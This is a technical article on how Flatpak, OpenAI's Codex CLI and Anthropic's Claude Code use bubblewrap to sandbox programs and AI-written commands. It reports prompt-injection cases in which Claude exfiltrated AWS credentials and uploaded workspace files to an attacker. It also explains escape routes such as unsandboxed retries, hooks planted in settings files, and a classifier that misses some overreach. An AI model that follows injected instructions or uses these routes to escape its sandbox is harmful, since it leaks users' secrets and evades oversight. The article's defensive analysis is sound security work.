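Some permissions allow more than their names suggest. Replying to tux3 (2018) in *Application isolation*, a discussion on the news site LWN, McVittie called permissions "gaps in the sandbox boundary" and said that an application allowed to play sound through PulseAudio could also record it. Access to X11, the older display system, is worse because an application can easily misuse it against other programs. Almost every Linux desktop application used X11 when Larsson described the permissions on GNOME's blog in January 2017. He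 admitted that very few applications worked in the full sandbox and that most of the ones people ran were "not sandboxed".

### Changes since Larsson's posts

Larsson's description of the layout is still correct, and network access is still all or nothing. Most of the changes in Flatpak's current documentation let packagers request narrower permissions. A game that needs a controller once had to request access to every device, but since version 1.15.6 it can request access to input devices alone. Version 1.15.11 added a way to ask the user for access to individual USB devices.

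Since Flatpak 1.17.0, permissions can also depend on conditions. For example, a packager can request X11 only for sessions without Wayland, or request all devices only where Flatpak is too old to support the `input` permission. The same version added the `host-root` permission, which gives the application a view of the host system at `/run/host/root` with no exclusions.

### Assumption 1: nothing is visible until it is allowed

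Flatpak's design depends on six assumptions that its documentation doesn't list. One is that a sandbox should hide whatever nobody has asked for, which is why it starts with an empty root. A list of files to hide would never be complete, because any new program may store a password somewhere unexpected in the home directory. A packager who forgets to add a directory to an empty root gets a broken application and probably a bug report, whereas forgetting to hide one would expose it without anyone noticing.

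Flatpak makes some exceptions. Every application can see the host's fonts and icons, the machine's ID and parts of `/sys`. Most environment variables also pass into the sandbox unless the user adds `--clear-env`. Flatpak removes some that would cause trouble, such as `LD_PRELOAD` and `PYTHONPATH`, but if a user has exported an access token in a shell, an application started from that shell can read it. The seccomp filter takes the opposite approach and allows any system call that Flatpak's developers didn't think to block.

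### Assumption 2: the program brings its own runtime

Flatpak can leave out the host's `/usr` because the application doesn't need it. In a history of the project on GNOME's blog, Larsson named security updates and less duplication as advantages of runtimes, besides portability. The arrangement works because a packager knows in advance which libraries and helper programs a desktop application will use.

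Development tools don't fit so well, because a programmer may want to use the compiler already on the machine. The `host-os` permission makes the host's programs visible under `/run/host`, but the sandbox's search path includes only `/app/bin` and `/usr/bin`, and the host programs may not find their libraries. An application can instead use `flatpak-spawn --host` to run a command on the host without a sandbox. Flatpak allows this only if the application has access to the D-Bus service `org.freedesktop.Flatpak`.

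### Assumption 3: permissions are declared before the run

Bubblewrap finishes building the file tree before it starts the program, so Flatpak must have the program's permissions by then. Declaring them in the package also lets others check them. Flathub, the main hosting service for Flatpak applications, restricts which permissions a package may request, and software on the user's machine can show a warning about them.

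The declarations are "completely static", according to Flatpak's documentation, and can't contain variables. A packager can request `~/Documents` but not the user's current directory. The user would have to add that directory on the command line with `--filesystem`.

Flatpak relaxes the assumption with portals, which let a running application request more access, such as access to a file the user picks in a dialog. The user also hasn't necessarily agreed to the access an application declares. In 2017, Flatpak granted an installed application everything it had requested, and showing the list during installation was still a long-term plan.

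### Assumption 4: the program can't change its launcher or its permissions

Flatpak and the editor both run as user 1000, so file permissions don't protect Flatpak's files from the editor. If the editor could write to `~/.local/share/flatpak`, it could add `filesystems=host` to its own metadata and get access to the host's files at the next launch. This is a good reason to hide the directory even from applications with access to the home directory.

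Hiding it isn't enough, because an editor with home access can add a `flatpak override` command to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the bash shell runs when it starts. The next time the user opens a terminal, the command runs outside the sandbox and grants the editor the permissions listed in it. An application allowed to use `flatpak-spawn --host` can run the same command outside the sandbox immediately. So the assumption holds only for applications without these broad permissions.

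### Assumption 5: one sandbox holds the whole program for its lifetime

Flatpak applies one set of permissions to an application, and every process the application starts inherits the same sandbox, so an editor's plug-in can do whatever the editor can. This suits desktop programs, whose parts have to share windows, settings and open files, and users can understand permissions more easily when they apply to a whole application. But an editor that has network access for updates still has it while displaying a file from a stranger.

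An application can reduce this risk by using `flatpak-spawn --sandbox` to request a second sandbox with fewer permissions. A browser could open a web page there without access to the user's saved passwords. Without that option, sandboxes of the same application share files. If the user starts the editor twice, both copies use the same private directory and normally the same `/tmp`.

### Assumption 6: the files used in setup are safe to build on

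Bubblewrap mounts whatever is at the paths in its arguments, so Flatpak has to ensure that those paths lead to the intended files. The runtime and the application's own files are normally safe, because Flatpak installs them and the sandbox mounts them read-only.

The editor can, however, change anything in its private directory, and Flatpak uses that directory again at the next launch, when it binds `data` to `/var/data` and looks for the library index in `.ld.so`. If the editor has replaced a directory with a symbolic link, Flatpak may follow the link to a place the editor should not be able to reach.

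Researchers found several flaws of this kind in 2026. In April, Solar Designer forwarded four of Flatpak's advisories to a security mailing list (*4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078*, 2026). Two described flaws that any Flatpak application could exploit. In CVE-2026-34078, an application could start a second sandbox and ask Flatpak to share a symbolic link with it. Flatpak mounted the link's target, which let the application read and write files on the host and run code there. CVE-2026-34079, in the code that removes old library indexes, let an application delete files anywhere on the host.

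According to a patch published by AlmaLinux, Flatpak fixed CVE-2026-34078 in part by opening the runtime and application directories and passing on their file descriptors instead of their paths. A file descriptor keeps referring to the same directory even if someone later puts a symbolic link at its old path.

That didn't protect the private directory. In August, *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities* (McVittie, 2026) announced fixes for ten more flaws. One let an application use symbolic links in its data directories to read and write the host's whole file system. Another, again involving `.ld.so`, let an application write files with fixed names outside the sandbox. The Flatpak team believed all earlier versions had both flaws, so the assumption had probably been wrong for the private directory for years before anyone reported it.

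## How Codex CLI uses bubblewrap

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The user describes a task, an AI model chooses shell commands, and Codex runs them on the user's machine. Flatpak can read an application's permissions from a file written by its packager, but no such file exists for a command the model has just written. Codex therefore applies one general policy. By default, a command can read whatever the user can read, write only in the workspace and in temporary directories such as `/tmp`, and use no network. If a command needs more access, Codex asks the user.

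### From Landlock to bubblewrap

Codex originally limited file access with Landlock, a Linux security feature that lets an ordinary process restrict which files it and its children can use. A seccomp filter blocked network access, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*.

A Landlock rule that allows writing to a directory also covers everything below it, so Codex couldn't use one to make a project writable but keep its `.git` directory read-only. OpenAI's engineers had written a 339-line file to work around this. It created user and mount namespaces, bind-mounted each protected directory onto itself, made the mount read-only, and dropped its own capabilities. These steps are much of what bubblewrap does. The code also stopped with an error if a protected directory didn't exist.

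OpenAI's engineers added bubblewrap to Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): vendor bubblewrap and wire it with FFI (#10413)* copied the tool's source code into the Codex repository. A second change, OpenAI's *feat(linux-sandbox): add bwrap support (#9938)*, let Codex use it through a setting that was off by default. The engineers wanted "a more uniform filesystem isolation model", with an explicit list of writable directories, read-only exceptions inside them and finer control of the network.

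Codex's developers compiled bubblewrap into the Codex program so users didn't have to install it. The code this replaced checked for an installed `bwrap` and, if there was none, printed installation commands for several Linux distributions.

On 11 March, OpenAI made bubblewrap the default, and the change reached users in version 0.115.0. The switch ended support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which can't create user namespaces. Users can still choose the Landlock sandbox with `use_legacy_landlock`, but OpenAI says this weakens the default protection.

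### The arguments for one command

Suppose user 1000 starts Codex in `/home/user/project`, leaves the network off, and the model chooses `make test`. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the README of the helper program that starts bubblewrap, describes most of the arguments. A test in the February code supplies the rest. Together they give approximately this command:

```
bwrap --new-session --die-with-parent \
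      --ro-bind / / \
      --dev-bind /dev/null /dev/null \
      --bind /tmp /tmp \
      --bind /home/user/project /home/user/project \
      --ro-bind /home/user/project/.git   /home/user/project/.git \
      --ro-bind /home/user/project/.codex /home/user/project/.codex \
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --proc /proc \
      --argv0 codex-linux-sandbox \
      -- HELPER make test
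```

The first bind makes the host's whole file tree visible but read-only. Bubblewrap's ordinary bind mounts disable device files, so `/dev/null` needs `--dev-bind` to keep working. The project then becomes writable, and the next two binds make `.git` and `.codex` read-only again. These two must come after the project is made writable.

`.git` can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, and `.codex` can contain settings for Codex. `git commit` has to write to `.git`, which is read-only in the sandbox, so the command fails there and Codex has to ask the user to allow it outside. In some projects, `.git` is only a small file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, and Codex protects that directory too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists `.agents` as protected.

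If `.codex` doesn't exist yet, Codex mounts `/dev/null` at that path so the command can't create the directory. The mount would leave an empty file in the real project unless Codex removed it afterwards.

Codex passes `--unshare-user` because bubblewrap automatically creates a user namespace for ordinary users but not for root. In a container, a process can have user ID 0 but lack `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Without the option, bubblewrap failed in that case with `Creating new namespace failed: Operation not permitted`. OpenAI's *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns (#13624)* corrected this in March.

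Containers can also forbid mounting a new `/proc`. To detect this, the February code first ran the program `true` in a trial sandbox and checked for a mount error. If the error appeared, Codex left out `--proc`, so the sandboxed command could still see the container's `/proc`, which lists processes outside the sandbox.

`HELPER` stands for Codex's own program and its options. Codex is a single executable that acts as the sandbox helper when it starts under the name `codex-linux-sandbox`, so it needs `--argv0`. The helper runs once outside the sandbox to build the arguments and again inside it, where it sets `no_new_privs`, installs the seccomp filter and starts `make test`.

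Bubblewrap already sets `no_new_privs`, so the second call to set it has no effect. OpenAI's engineers avoided setting it before bubblewrap started because, according to a comment in the code, "many `bwrap` deployments rely on setuid", though few still did by February 2026.

Bubblewrap could also have installed the seccomp filter, but installing it later is useful when Codex sends traffic through a filtering proxy. The helper needs Unix sockets to set up the proxy connection, and the filter blocks new ones. In April, OpenAI made the processes that maintain this connection non-dumpable, so the confined command can't read or change their memory.

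The README doesn't list an IPC namespace, so sandboxed commands can presumably still access the host's System V shared memory. They can also see the host's socket files. A read-only mount doesn't stop them from connecting to a socket, so the seccomp filter has to prevent them from using services such as D-Bus.

### A writable directory inside a denied one

Codex's permission rules can be nested. In OpenAI's example, `/repo` is writable, `/repo/a` is denied and `/repo/a/b` is writable again. These bubblewrap arguments would produce that result:

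```
--ro-bind / /
--bind /repo /repo
--tmpfs /repo/a
--bind /repo/a/b /repo/a/b
--remount-ro /repo/a
```

The tmpfs covers the real `/repo/a` with an empty directory. Bubblewrap can still bind the real `/repo/a/b` into the tmpfs because it takes the source from the host's file tree. The last argument makes only the tmpfs read-only.

| File | What the command can do |
|---|---|
| `/repo/main.c` | Read and change it |
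| `/repo/a/key.txt` | Nothing, because the file isn't there |
| `/repo/a/b/output.txt` | Read and change it |

Codex gets this order by applying broader paths before narrower ones. If it handled all the writable directories before the denied ones, the tmpfs would also cover `/repo/a/b`. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.115.0 list a fix for reopening writable directories under denied parents.

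When two rules name the same path, denial takes precedence over writing, and writing over reading, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

### Why Codex starts with everything visible

Flatpak's sandbox hides anything that hasn't been requested, whereas Codex uses `--ro-bind / /` to let a command see the whole filesystem but limit what it can change.

The main reason is that Flatpak's second assumption, that a program brings its own runtime, doesn't hold for `make test`. The tests may need a compiler in `/usr/bin`, header files in `/usr/include`, a Python interpreter in the home directory and a cache of downloaded packages. These needs differ between projects, and the model may not be able to list them before the command runs. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, gives a similar reason in *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (2026), the Japanese version of a post about the sandbox. He says OpenAI built the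 sandbox so that Codex could work in the user's existing environment, within limits that the user controls.

The cloud version of Codex is closer to Flatpak's design. It runs commands in OpenAI-managed containers, and a setup phase installs the project's dependencies before the agent starts. Any secrets the user configured for setup are removed before the agent runs. But the user has to reproduce the project's environment in the container, and a test that passes there may fail on the user's machine.

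However, a command can use the host's compilers without access to the whole home directory. A sandbox can start empty and add the host's `/usr` and the project, as in the earlier shell example. Many builds would work there, but others would fail because they need a tool installed elsewhere. Exposing everything avoids those failures, but it also lets commands read the whole home directory, which users are less likely to notice than a failed build.

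### What a command can read

Codex's older sandbox modes, `read-only` and `workspace-write`, let commands read the full filesystem, as OpenAI confirmed when it reorganised the permissions code in April. Codex still uses these modes unless the user or an administrator selects a newer permission profile.

A command can therefore read the SSH keys in `~/.ssh`, the cloud credentials in `~/.aws/credentials` and the `.env` files of other projects, which often contain passwords.

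Without network access, the command can't send these secrets anywhere itself, but Codex sends the command's output to the company running the model as part of the conversation. If the command is `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, that output includes the credentials. A command can also copy a key into the workspace, and the user may later publish it with the rest of the project.

The danger is greater if the user sets `network_access = true` without turning on Codex's network proxy, because one command can then read a key and send it to any server. This can happen even if the model isn't malicious. OpenAI warns of prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page.

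### What denied paths can recover

A permission profile can deny access to particular files. The simplest approach is to list the known secrets, such as `~/.ssh`, and leave everything else readable. Flatpak avoids this kind of list by starting with an empty root.

Profiles can also start with very little. The entry `:minimal` makes readable only the system paths that common tools need, and the user adds the rest. Someone who builds Rust programs might write this:

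```
default_permissions = "rust-build"

[permissions.rust-build.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.cargo" = "read"
"~/.rustup" = "read"
"~/.cargo/credentials.toml" = "deny"

[permissions.rust-build.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

This restores most of Flatpak's first assumption, but the second still fails. `~/.ssh` is now hidden without its own rule. The `credentials.toml` line is still needed because Cargo, Rust's package manager, can store a publishing token in the same directory as its programs. Starting from an empty filesystem means the user has fewer secrets to remember to hide, but some remain in directories the build needs.

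The last line denies access to every file in the workspace whose name ends in `.env`. Bubblewrap can't apply such a pattern, so Codex searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox and masks each one. It searches with `rg` if available and with its own equivalent otherwise. If `rg` fails with an unexpected error, Codex doesn't start the command.

The masks cover only the files that the search found. If another program creates a `.env` file while a development server is running in the sandbox, the server can read that file. Users can speed up the search by limiting its depth with `glob_scan_max_depth`, but files below that depth stay readable.

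If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, or the user passes `--sandbox`, Codex normally ignores the profile and uses the older sandbox mode. A user could therefore write the profile above and still run every command with the whole home directory readable.

### The failure on Ubuntu

Soon after version 0.115.0 came out, Codex's sandbox stopped working for some Ubuntu users. Their installed `/usr/bin/bwrap` worked, but the copy inside Codex failed with one of these errors:

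```
bwrap: setting up uid map: Permission denied
bwrap: loopback: Failed RTM_NEWADDR: Operation not permitted
```

The cause was AppArmor, a kernel security module that applies a set of rules, called a profile, to a program according to its path. Ubuntu uses it to restrict user namespaces to programs whose profile allows them. OpenAI traced the failure to the profile `bwrap-userns-restrict`, which allows them for `/usr/bin/bwrap`. The copy inside Codex had a different path, so the profile didn't cover it.

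On 17 March, OpenAI changed Codex to use `/usr/bin/bwrap` if it exists and the bundled copy otherwise. The fix reached users in version 0.116.0, according to the Codex release notes. OpenAI had bundled bubblewrap so that users wouldn't need to install it, but its *Sandbox* now tells Linux users to install the distribution's package first. The distribution can then also fix a flaw in `bwrap` without waiting for a new version of Codex.

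Codex has since changed the rule again and now uses the first `bwrap` on the user's search path. It ignores any copy in the current directory, because a project could put a fake `bwrap` there that Codex would run without a sandbox. On Ubuntu, the new rule could bring back the old failure for someone who has another copy ahead of `/usr/bin` on the path, for example in `~/.local/bin`.

System copies of bubblewrap older than 0.9.0 don't support `--argv0`, so Codex now leaves the option out for them. In April, OpenAI also added a check that warns users at startup if `bwrap` can't create the namespaces.

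### Whether `bwrap` is a trusted file again

Ubuntu's developers at first refused to give `bwrap` this permission. In September 2023, they prepared profiles for programs that legitimately needed user namespaces, including Flatpak. They left out `bwrap` because it can start any program in a new user namespace, so malware could use it to get around the restriction. They also left out the `unshare` command, according to Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*.

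The later profile tries to address this objection by letting `bwrap` use capabilities while it builds the sandbox but denying them to the programs that `bwrap` starts.

This arrangement resembles the old setuid mode in that the permission belongs to a particular file. If user 1000 copies `/usr/bin/bwrap` to the home directory, the copy contains the same code but can't build a sandbox, just as a copy of a setuid program loses its special privileges. In both cases, the permission is available to anyone who runs the original file, which only root can replace.

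With the AppArmor profile, `bwrap` has much less power than in setuid mode. It has capabilities only inside its new user namespace, so an attacker who took control of it would still need a kernel flaw to become root.

Even so, the profile weakens the argument that bubblewrap isn't a security boundary between the user and the system, because users on an Ubuntu machine with this restriction can't write their own program to do what `bwrap` does. A bug that let malware keep the capabilities `bwrap` uses during setup would give it access to kernel code that Ubuntu had tried to block, such as the firewall code that contained CVE-2016-3135. Larsson used to argue for setuid bubblewrap on the grounds that it offers a safer subset of user namespaces. That argument therefore applies again on these machines, but without the risk of a setuid program.

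The special status lasts only while AppArmor's restriction on unprivileged user namespaces is on. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Sandbox* page told users with this problem to set `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` to 0, which lets every program on the machine create user namespaces with full capabilities inside them. The current page recommends loading the `bwrap` profile instead and keeps the old command as a last resort. Ubuntu 25.04 includes the profile in its standard `apparmor` package, but users of Ubuntu 24.04 may have to install it from a package of additional profiles.

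## How Claude Code uses bubblewrap

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands written by the AI model Claude. On Linux, it can run them inside bubblewrap.

### Why Anthropic added a sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gave two reasons for the sandbox, one of which was to interrupt users less. Claude Code had been asking for approval before most commands and edits, and people who constantly click "approve" may stop reading what they approve. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts, and the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. Most of the commands may have deserved approval, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

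The other reason was to limit the damage from prompt injection. If a web page or a README file misleads Claude, the sandbox should stop the resulting command from changing system files or sending the user's secrets to the attacker.

Flatpak guards against applications whose publishers the user doesn't fully trust. Claude Code's sandbox often runs programs that the user does trust, such as `curl`, but that can do harm with the wrong arguments. Depending on its arguments, `curl` can download a library or upload a private key. The sandbox also guards against a threat closer to Flatpak's, a downloaded package whose harmful code runs during a build.

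Claude's own judgement may offer little protection against a malicious prompt. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step was to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access can stop such an attack, because the instruction doesn't look suspicious when it comes from the user.

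Anthropic has since also reduced permission prompts with auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions. The classifier catches about 83% of cases where Claude goes beyond what the user wanted. Because auto mode already reduces prompts but the classifier misses some of these cases, containment is now the stronger reason to turn on the sandbox.

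### One sandbox for each command

The sandbox is off by default, but users can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. Upkeep is one likely reason for this default, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance".

Claude Code creates a separate sandbox for each shell command. It does this through sandbox-runtime, an open-source package from Anthropic that uses bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS.

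According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can by default read most files on the computer, including `~/.aws/credentials` and those in `~/.ssh`. It can write only to the workspace, a per-user temporary directory and any directories the user has added. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace with no connection to the machine's network. It can reach other hosts only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each host against an initially empty list of allowed domains.

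Commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, which may include access tokens. The user can remove a variable from the sandbox or mask it. For example, if the user masks `GH_TOKEN` and names `api.github.com` as the only host that should receive it, a command in the sandbox gets a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token in requests to that host. If the command prints the variable or sends it elsewhere, it reveals only the placeholder. To insert the real token, the proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic, which it does only if the user turns on an experimental setting.

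Claude Code blocks Unix sockets with a seccomp filter, but the filter is optional. Without it, the sandbox still runs, but a command may be able to connect to a service on the host through its socket file. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, effectively gives a command access to the whole host.

### Approving a host while a command waits

Flatpak's third assumption is that a program's permissions are declared before it runs. In Claude Code, this holds for each command's file permissions but not for its network permissions.

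Suppose Claude runs `npm install` in Manual mode, where the user approves most actions, and the package registry isn't on the list of allowed domains. When `npm` tries to connect, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the host while the command waits in its sandbox. Choosing "Yes" lets the connection through and allows the host for the rest of the session. "Yes, and don't ask again" also allows it in future sessions.

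This is possible because the proxy runs outside the sandbox and can accept a new host at any time, but bubblewrap finishes setting up the file tree before the command starts. If `kubectl` needs to write to `~/.kube`, the user has to add that directory to `filesystem.allowWrite`, and the change takes effect only from the next command.

Flatpak's portals also grant access during a run, but a portal can limit that access to one file that the user picks. When the user approves a host in Claude Code, every later command in the session can access everything at that host. If the user allows `github.com` so that a build can download a library, a later command can upload a key there.

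Declaring permissions in advance, as Flatpak packagers do, gives people time to review them. A Claude Code user asked to approve a host in the middle of a task may not know whether the build needs it. But a Flatpak packager who declares network access has to request the whole network, while a Claude Code user can approve a single host. For a build that downloads from two or three servers, approving each host when the build requests it probably leaves less exposed.

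Auto mode comes closer to Flatpak's approach of declaring access in advance. Before a command starts, Claude lists the extra hosts it needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. The approval applies only to that command. If the command tries to reach another host, the proxy refuses, and Claude runs the command again with that host added. However, an attacker may have misled the model that writes the list, and the only reviewer may be another model.

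In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all checks, the proxy allows any host that the user hasn't explicitly denied. The user can prevent this by setting `strictAllowlist`, which makes the proxy refuse every host outside the allowlist.

### Retrying a command outside the sandbox

When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may run it again with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The second attempt has all of the user's access. In a terminal session, the permission mode normally determines who approves it:

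| Permission mode | Approval of the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user decides |
| Auto | The classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses the retry |
| `bypassPermissions` | The command runs without approval |

If a user has an existing rule that allows all `curl` commands, Claude Code can also retry `curl` outside the sandbox without a prompt. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid prompts for sandboxed commands may not expect this. The user can restore the prompt by adding an "ask" rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which takes precedence.

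Only Flatpak applications with a specific permission can use `flatpak-spawn --host` to run commands outside their sandbox, but Claude Code can ask to retry any failed command outside its sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that "a persuasive injected prompt or a fatigued approval click" can lead Claude Code to run a command unsandboxed. An attacker who has misled Claude could tell it to request the retry, and containment would then depend on the approvals the sandbox was meant to replace.

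Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off the retry. Claude's commands then run outside the sandbox only if they match `excludedCommands`, a list of exceptions. Because exceptions must again be declared in advance, this setting is the better choice for anyone who uses the sandbox for containment.

Excluding a command from the sandbox still requires care. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, so a user might exclude `docker compose *`. But `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file in the workspace, and Claude can edit that file before running the command outside the sandbox.

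### Files that Claude Code later loads

Flatpak's fourth assumption is that the program can't change its launcher or its permissions. Claude Code keeps some settings in `.claude/settings.json`, which is inside the workspace, where commands can write. This file can define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs at certain moments, such as the start of a session. `.mcp.json` can list MCP servers, which are separate programs that give Claude extra tools, such as one for querying a database.

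Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, so a sandboxed command that could add a hook could escape the sandbox in the next session.

Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code protected `.claude/settings.local.json` but left `.claude/settings.json` unprotected if the file didn't exist at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook that would run outside the sandbox when the user restarted Claude Code. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-25725.

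Claude Code now denies writes to a longer list of protected paths, even where the surrounding directory is writable:

| Location | Protected paths include | Risk if a command could write there |
|---|---|---|
| The workspace and the directories above it | `.claude` settings and hooks, `.mcp.json` | The command could give itself permissions or add a hook or MCP server |
| The workspace | `.bashrc`, `.gitconfig`, `.vscode`, and the hooks and configuration in `.git` | A shell, Git or an editor could later run the attacker's code |
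| The top level of the workspace | `HEAD`, `objects`, `refs`, `config` | Git could mistake the workspace for a bare repository |
| The user's `~/.claude` | Most of its contents | The command could change settings for every project |

A bare repository is a Git repository without a separate `.git` directory, so its hooks and configuration are at the top level. A command that created the right files there could make Git load the attacker's configuration. On Linux, Claude Code also deletes a `HEAD` file or an `objects` or `refs` directory that appears at the top level while a command is running.

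Users can't exempt a protected path by adding it to `allowWrite`. They can only turn off the sandbox's file restrictions altogether.

Unlike Codex, Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can make Git run other programs, so Git can still record commits, but other Git commands can fail. For example, `git checkout` stops with the error `unable to unlink old` if it has to replace a file in `.claude/skills`.

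Flatpak mostly protects its settings by hiding the directory that holds them. Claude Code can't hide the workspace, so its developers have to list every file that could be dangerous. If a new version loads another kind of file, they have to remember to add it. The 2026 flaw came from a missing entry in that list.

The list also can't protect the user from changes to the project's own code. A command can add a line to the `Makefile` that will run with full access the next time the user types `make` in an ordinary terminal. Blocking such changes would stop the agent from doing its job. The fourth assumption can hold for Claude Code's own settings, but not for everything the user later runs. Commands can also create symbolic links in the workspace.

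An attacker can sometimes run code without using a sandboxed command. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a repository's `.claude/settings.json`, and it ran when someone downloaded the repository and started Claude Code there. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement before it loads such settings.

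Even in a trusted folder, the repository's settings can loosen the sandbox, for example by adding entries to `excludedCommands`. Claude Code ignores such settings if an administrator has turned off the unsandboxed retry, or if the user has done so with the `--settings` option at startup. Turning off the retry in the user's ordinary settings file isn't enough.

### Placeholders for missing files

A read-only bind mount can't protect `.claude/settings.json` if the file doesn't exist yet, so on Linux, Claude Code creates an empty, read-only file at that path while the command runs. Like Codex, it has to remove this placeholder afterwards.

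If something kills Claude Code before the cleanup, the placeholders stay in the real project. Later sessions make them read-only again, which can stop Claude Code from saving the user's choices, so a user who selects "Yes, and don't ask again" may get the same question in the next session. `claude doctor` reports leftover placeholders, and the user can delete them when no other Claude Code session is running in that project.

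### What runs outside the sandbox

Flatpak's fifth assumption is that the whole program runs in one sandbox for its lifetime. Claude Code's main process, however, normally runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Hooks, local MCP servers and Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages also run outside it. The built-in tools are part of Claude Code, so Claude can use them without starting a shell command.

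If a user adds `~/.ssh` to `filesystem.denyRead`, running `cat` on a key in that directory fails in the sandbox, but the setting doesn't affect Claude's Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. A `Read` deny rule for the directory is safer because Claude Code applies it to both the Read tool and the sandbox. Similarly, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages.

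Sandboxed commands and unsandboxed tools also work on the same files, which can create new flaws. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026) reports a flaw on macOS, CVE-2026-88968, that let sandboxed code make Claude's Edit tool change a file outside the workspace.

Separate sandboxes have an advantage over Flatpak's single one because each command can have different network access. In auto mode, `npm install` can have access to the package registry, and the tests that follow can run with no network access. But Claude Code's commands share the workspace and the temporary directory, so a malicious package can leave code there for a later command to run.

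### Confining the whole agent

Users can instead start Claude Code itself through sandbox-runtime with the `srt` command. Bubblewrap then confines the built-in tools, hooks and MCP servers along with the shell commands. This restores the fifth assumption. It also makes the unsandboxed retry less dangerous, because a command that leaves the inner sandbox still runs inside the outer one.

Anthropic considers the command sandbox not enough on its own for fully unattended runs. It recommends running sessions that skip permission prompts in sandbox-runtime, a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the three because it has its own kernel.

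Confining the whole agent makes the fourth assumption harder to maintain. Claude Code has to write to `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json`, so the user has to make them writable in the sandbox. The runtime automatically protects some project files, such as `.mcp.json` and Git's hooks, but the user has to deny writes to other sensitive settings. Otherwise, a session could save a hook that runs the next time the user starts Claude Code outside the sandbox.

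On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files only at launch. If Claude clones a repository later, the list doesn't include that repository's hooks. Anthropic therefore advises users who leave a session unattended to review everything it created.

The agent also has to reach Anthropic's servers, and that connection can leak data. An outside report described such a leak in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork has to reach.

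For Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. sandbox-runtime's proxy normally checks only host names, so it would presumably allow the same upload.

Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's main process out because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that Claude runs stayed inside, and Anthropic considers the move's effect on security minimal.

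### When bubblewrap is missing

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs both bubblewrap and `socat`, a program that relays traffic to the proxy. If either is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. A user who turns on the sandbox but misses the warning could believe it is working.

Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. Turning off the unsandboxed retry doesn't have this effect, so a user who wants every command confined needs both settings:

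```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

An installed `bwrap` can still fail, for example if AppArmor blocks it or a container forbids mounting a new `/proc`. In such a container, each sandboxed command stops with a `bwrap` error unless the user sets `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, which exposes the container's existing `/proc`. Anthropic recommends this setting only where the container already provides enough isolation.

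The sandbox can also start normally but fail to restrict network access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in sandbox-runtime before version 0.0.16. If the user allowed no domains, which should have been the strictest policy, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network restrictions.

A user can check the file restrictions by asking Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which should fail unless the home directory is writable in the sandbox. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually doesn't test the restrictions, because in most sessions those commands run outside the sandbox.

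## When the sandboxed program writes the files used in setup

Flatpak's sixth assumption is that the files used in setup are safe. Bubblewrap relied on a similar assumption until August 2026. When it created a file or directory in the sandbox's new tree, a symbolic link in untrusted content could redirect it to a location on the host.

### A link out of the new tree

During setup, a symbolic link whose target begins with `/` can lead outside the sandbox, because `/` then holds both the host's tree, at `/oldroot`, and the sandbox's, at `/newroot`. Such a link can no longer lead outside once the sandbox is finished.

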